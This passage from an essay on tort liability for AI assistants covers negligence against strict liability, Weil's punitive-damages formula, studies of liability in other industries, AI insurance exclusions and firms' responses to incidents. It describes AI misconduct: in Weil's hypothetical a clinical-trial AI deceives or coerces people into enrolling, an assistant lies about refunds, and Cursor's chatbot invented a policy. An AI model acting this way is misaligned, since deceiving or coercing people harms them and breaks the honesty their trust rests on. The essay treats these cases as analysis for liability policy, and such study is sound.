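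Customer-service errors are unlikely to cause harm on that scale, but they could still bankrupt a small deployer. Under Lior's rule for systems with several principals, the victims could then claim from the developer. This would give the developer a reason to check deployers' finances. Another remedy is to make insurance compulsory, because a firm has little reason to insure voluntarily against damages it could never pay.

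### Precautions and records that courts can see

A court can require only the precautions it can observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A negligence rule gives the driver little reason to check, since nobody can prove afterwards whether it happened. Under strict liability, the driver benefits from any precaution that prevents accidents.

A deployer can easily show a court a certificate, a list of completed tests or a written safety policy. It is harder to show whether the tests resembled real conversations or whether anybody read the results carefully. A firm under a negligence rule may therefore spend more on evidence that is easy to show than its customers need. Under strict liability, a firm pays only for the errors that customers notice and pursue, so it has an incentive to discourage claims. If the hotel made no effort to prevent errors but used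 a tedious complaints form to cut the claim rate from 30% to 10%, it would save $200,000 in damages, and customers would lose as much as before.

Firms can also avoid creating evidence. In the hotel example, a court that requires only basic testing might expect more from a hotel that has discovered a particular fault. A hotel that investigates its remaining errors therefore risks having to pay for the deeper work, while one that never looks spends only $200,000. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that firms sometimes hide investigation findings so that claimants cannot use them to prove negligence.

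Strict liability would not necessarily solve this problem. A claimant would still have to prove that the firm's system caused the harm, and evidence of serious misconduct could still lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model or to provide access through its own servers. The servers can record how people use the model, which makes it easier for victims to trace an attack to it. The developer could therefore have a reason to offer the download, even though it is riskier. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to consider that a court might call this choice careless.

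*Catastrophic Liability* takes the opposite view, arguing from case studies of other industries that transparency reduces liability for responsible developers. Both can be right, because good records help a firm that acted on what it found and hurt one that did nothing. The law can strengthen the incentive to keep records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recommends requiring developers to document their risk management and open it to outside scrutiny. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logs. A court could therefore presume that missing logs would have supported the customer.

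Another approach is to protect firms that disclose problems. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal safe harbours for reporting risks. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, discusses a broader exchange, in which companies receive immunity from liability if they accept measures such as outside audits and publish information about their practices. In Shavell's model, complete immunity would remove expected liability, p(x)L, from the firm's costs, so liability would give it no reason to take precautions the auditor did not check. A narrower protection would avoid much of this problem by preventing claimants from using a voluntary report as evidence while still letting them sue over the harm.

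### Weil's punitive damages

Multiplying damages can make a firm pay for harm that some victims do not claim for, but it does not cover a disaster so large that nobody could collect compensation. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once damages would bankrupt a company, any further harm makes no financial difference to it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes compulsory liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI, and paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

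Weil's main idea is to charge companies for catastrophic risk when a related but smaller accident happens. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some become ill. These patients can sue for their injuries, but the incident also suggests that the system might have caused something much worse. If releasing it created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would set total punitive damages at one millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy.

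*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives his formula for one claimant's share, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation. CP is the claimant's ordinary damages, and CT is all the harm for which victims could expect ordinary damages. EP measures how closely the claimant's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they would reduce the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the harms in CT.

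Suppose N is $1 billion, CT is $50 million and a claimant's own damages are $500,000, which is 1% of the ordinary damages. The punitive award is then 1% of N, or $10 million, if the injury has an average connection to the catastrophic risk. If the connection is half as strong, the award is $5 million.

Under the formula, a company gets little credit for preventing small accidents unless it also reduces the larger danger. If it halved the ordinary harm without changing N, each remaining claimant would receive a larger punitive award. But if it prevented every small accident, it would pay no punitive damages, even if the catastrophic risk remained. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that companies might eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk, which is why he gives so much weight to the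 connection between them.

Juries would also need an estimate of N. Weil suggests testing whether a system could cause particular disasters and how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the expected harm would give a minimum figure, since the tests would miss some possibilities. The estimate should use what the company knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. These calculations would be far less certain than an estimate of a hotel guest's taxi fare, and small changes in the assumed probability of extinction could change the award enormously.

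Most mistakes by customer-service assistants would lead to little or no extra payment. The hotel could prevent the error about step-free access by correcting a room record, which would do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. The proposal might matter more when an assistant lies to a customer about a refund. Training the underlying model to be less willing to deceive customers might also make it less dangerous in other settings, and the developer is usually the company that could do this.

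## What happened when liability rules changed

The care model predicts that firms prevent more harm when they have to pay for more of it. Researchers have tested this prediction on workplaces, roads, aircraft and medical devices, with mixed results. The evidence on AI assistants is more limited and mostly concerns what insurers will cover and how firms react to complaints.

### Workplaces and roads

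Workers' compensation resembles strict liability in that an injured employee receives benefits without proving that the employer was careless. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined data from a 1982 survey of American households with federal records of deaths at work. They examined how death rates varied with benefit levels and estimated that the rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation.

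Viscusi and Moore concluded that the effect of higher premiums on employers outweighed any tendency of higher benefits to make workers less careful. Large employers save money by preventing accidents because their premiums depend mainly on their own injury records, while small employers' premiums depend much more on the industry average. The study's main weakness is that it covers a single year, when places with generous benefits may also have differed in other ways. The 20% figure is also an extrapolation well beyond the data, to a country with no compensation scheme.

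By 1975, 16 American states had reduced drivers' liability by adopting no-fault car insurance, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries and victims can sue the other driver only in more serious cases. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this led to more deaths. Most of these states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, so it was hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

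*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) used data from every state for 1970 to 1998 to compare no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits. After adjusting for national trends and lasting differences between states, it estimated that limiting lawsuits increased road deaths by about 6%. Liability seems to have made drivers more careful, even though the risk of dying already gave them a strong reason to avoid crashes.

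Insurance seems to have had the opposite effect. Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each one-point fall in that share increased traffic deaths by about 2%, probably because newly insured drivers took less care. *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, found that deaths also rose when states required drivers to buy more insurance.

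The estimate for insurance is less secure than the one for no-fault laws. It was no longer statistically significant when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the years around each change in the law. They also could not rule out that some states changed their laws because they expected deaths to rise or fall.

Both results fit the care model, but neither compares negligence with strict liability, which is the choice courts would face with AI assistants.

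### Aircraft, cars and vaccines

Robert Martin's study of small aircraft comes closer to that comparison. He compared fatal accident rates from 1950 to 1969, before American manufacturers faced strict liability, with those from 1970 to 1989, when they did. Polinsky and Shavell report in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that the rate fell more slowly in the second period, even though the industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The study offers no sign that strict liability made flying safer, but it does not prove that strict liability was useless, because manufacturers may already have made the easiest improvements by 1970.

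A later study by Nelson and Drews found that strict liability increased accidents because it reduced sales of new aircraft, so people kept flying older, more dangerous ones. Something similar could happen if liability made new AI models more expensive and a small hotel kept using an old one.

Polinsky and Shavell found little effect in other industries either. John Graham could not detect any effect of product liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five safety problems in detail, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, and found that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation. Liability sometimes sped up an improvement but was never necessary for one. Richard Manning studied a childhood vaccine whose makers faced an average of two lawsuits a year in 1978–80 and 217 a year in 1985–87. The vaccine stayed essentially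 the same, perhaps because no safer version was ready.

These studies could easily miss small effects, because they rely mostly on overall accident figures, and other influences on safety were changing at the same time. Polinsky and Shavell still conclude that the costs of product liability probably exceed its benefits for many widely sold products. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) disputed this view, and *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) defended it.

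Their explanation is compatible with the care model. If customers and regulators already push a firm to take every worthwhile precaution, making it liable changes who pays for accidents but not how many there are. Customer pressure can be strong. Audi's sales, for example, fell by 69% after reports that some of its cars had accelerated without warning. Polinsky and Shavell accept that market pressure is much weaker when losses are small, rare, hidden or hard to trace to the product.

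Wrong answers from an AI assistant often fit that description. A customer who believes an invented refund policy has no reason to complain or switch shops. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about the benefits of liability are therefore less convincing for AI assistants than for cars, though their concern about legal costs is stronger when the losses are so small.

### Medical devices and their suppliers

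Liability can also change which products firms develop. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. It compared each company's rate of applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new devices before, during and after major lawsuits.

Companies became about 40% less likely to apply in the product categories involved in the lawsuits, which lasted seven years on average. Other companies selling the same kinds of device also applied less often, but the drop was about half as large. Applications recovered once the cases ended, and they did not fall in other product categories. This partly supports Shavell's prediction that liability makes a risky activity less common as well as safer.

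Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits also seemed safer. Injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of their reported problems, and companies filed more safety-related patents while the cases continued. The main weakness is that Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device. The new devices could also seem safer than they were if doctors avoided using them on their sickest patients.

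Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA kept some reports of device problems in a database that the public could not see. Researchers found that problems in the public records made lawsuits more likely, but problems in the hidden database did not. This finding is particularly relevant to small claims, because a stricter liability rule may similarly produce few of them if evidence of an assistant's errors stays in the deployer's private logs.

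Galasso and Luo also suggest that companies may delay redesigning a product during a lawsuit because claimants could use the change as evidence against them. The Hamm court used Aesthetify's repair in this way.

An earlier study shows how liability can affect a company's suppliers. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, a far richer company that had supplied a material used in the implants. Large suppliers had routinely warned device makers that testing the safety of implants was not the suppliers' responsibility, but patients sued anyway. Many suppliers then stopped selling materials for implants of any kind.

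In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had caused the lawsuits. Patenting of other implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This makes it less likely that the fall simply reflected patients' fear of implants. Patents measure invention rather than benefit to patients, so the study does not show how many of the lost implants would have been safe and useful.

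In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo say the same problem might arise in AI, because start-ups often depend on large suppliers and may go bankrupt when customers sue.

The implant case also shows a limit of Tsoy's model, in which a developer that becomes liable charges deployers a higher fee. A supplier that earns little from a risky use may instead stop supplying it. If courts made developers pay whenever a small clinic's assistant harmed a patient, some developers might refuse to supply clinics. The 1998 exemption resembles Judge Conway's distinction between Google's alleged help in building Character.AI and merely making a technology available. Such a distinction protects the supply of models but weakens developers' incentive to make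 general-purpose models safer.

### The gap for hotels and carriers

None of these studies measures what happened when hotels' or common carriers' own duties changed. The defendants in Martin's study were manufacturers of small aircraft, not carriers, and the aircraft were not scheduled airliners. *Product Safety and Quality Regulation*, in the Encyclopedia of Law & Economics, lists a 1983 article by Devra Golbe on railway safety, but in a bibliography on regulation, not liability.

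The claim that special duties made innkeepers and carriers more careful still rests mainly on theory and judges' expectations. Researchers could test it for carriers by comparing bus injuries and safety spending in New York and Arizona, before and after their courts stopped requiring carriers to use the highest degree of care, with the figures in states that kept the requirement.

### Insurance and indemnities for AI losses

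Insurance can strengthen or weaken the effect of liability, depending on how insurers set premiums. Most recent reports are about whether insurers will cover AI losses at all. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three optional exclusions written by ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. The broadest applies to general liability policies, which would normally pay if a hotel guest broke her wrist on the steps. It removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, arising from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content).

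A guest's taxi fare would more naturally fall under an errors-and-omissions policy, which covers financial losses caused by mistakes in a firm's services. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an exclusion for these policies that applies to almost any use of AI, including sending customers AI-generated messages. A hotel with both exclusions might have no insurance for either loss.

It is unclear how many firms are in this position. In July 2026, one of the people who wrote the ISO exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes said more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret them. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions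 policies.

Many other policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this omission could lead to disputes over which policy, if any, should pay. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could also cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

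Some insurers see a chance to sell separate cover for AI. In November, Cowbell announced a policy for smaller American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). Such policies may still be unusual. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, says most companies have not bought one (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026). She has a commercial interest in the problem, but her account fits the other reports.

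These reports do not give premiums, so they do not show whether a deployer with a well-tested assistant pays less. If premiums rise with the number of errors, insurance could work like workers' compensation for large employers. If every hotel pays the same premium, insurance could reduce care, as it seems to have done among drivers. An exclusion makes the hotel bear its own losses, which gives it a stronger reason to test its assistant but may leave customers unpaid if the hotel goes bankrupt.

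An indemnity from the developer could also protect a deployer. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over what their AI products generate. These promises do not cover a landlord whose assistant gives a tenant the wrong payment date. The landlord would have to negotiate a separate contract, and such contracts are usually private. Small deployers probably have little power to get such protection from a large developer.

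### How AI firms have responded

The clearest changes by AI firms have followed bad publicity or complaints rather than court judgments. In 2021 Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a child touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug. Amazon quickly blocked similar responses and promised better content filters, according to Haykel. The block changed the product, but the promise does not show how thoroughly Amazon looked for other dangerous suggestions.

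In April 2025 a bug kept logging users out of Cursor, an AI programming tool, when they switched devices. Its customer-service chatbot told them that a subscription covered only one device, a policy it had invented. Many customers cancelled. Cursor's chief executive apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-generated replies. Customers can treat labelled replies with caution, but labelling does not make the replies more accurate.

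Cursor responded as Polinsky and Shavell would expect. Its customers were programmers who often worked on several devices, so they noticed the supposed policy at once and could easily leave. A tenant who receives a wrong answer about a rent deadline has much less power to punish the landlord.

Lawsuits may have prompted some changes at companies that offer chatbots directly to the public. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued, Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Both companies also faced heavy press coverage and pressure from regulators and legislators, so the timing alone does not show that liability caused the changes.

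### Why AI assistants may respond differently

Road accidents mostly happen one at a time, while a single fault in an assistant can affect thousands of customers. This makes losses harder for insurers to predict, because a year with no claims may be followed by one with thousands. Liability could also be more effective for assistants, because an airline can protect all its passengers by correcting one answer its assistant gives, whereas safer roads require millions of drivers to change their behaviour.

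AI models also change much faster than factories or medical devices. An employer's past injuries help an insurer predict future ones because the work usually changes little. An assistant's record is less useful if the developer replaces the model every few months, since a new model may bring back old faults, as Claude Fable 5 did in Andon Labs' simulation. A lawsuit that lasted as long as the average device case would end long after the deployer had retired the model. Insurers may therefore have to rely more on current test results than on past claims, which would reward deployers that test each new model.

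Small losses are also harder for researchers to count. States record road deaths whether or not anybody sues, but there is no public register of customers who missed a refund because they believed an assistant. A study based on claims could be badly misleading, because a new law that made complaining easier might increase claims even as the assistant became more accurate. Researchers would need samples of conversations from before and after the change, and deployers would have to let them check the answers.

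Comparing states may not work well either. If Illinois made chatbot providers strictly liable, a national hotel chain might improve the one assistant it uses everywhere. Guests in Illinois and neighbouring Indiana would then get the same better answers, and someone comparing the two states could wrongly conclude that the law had done nothing.
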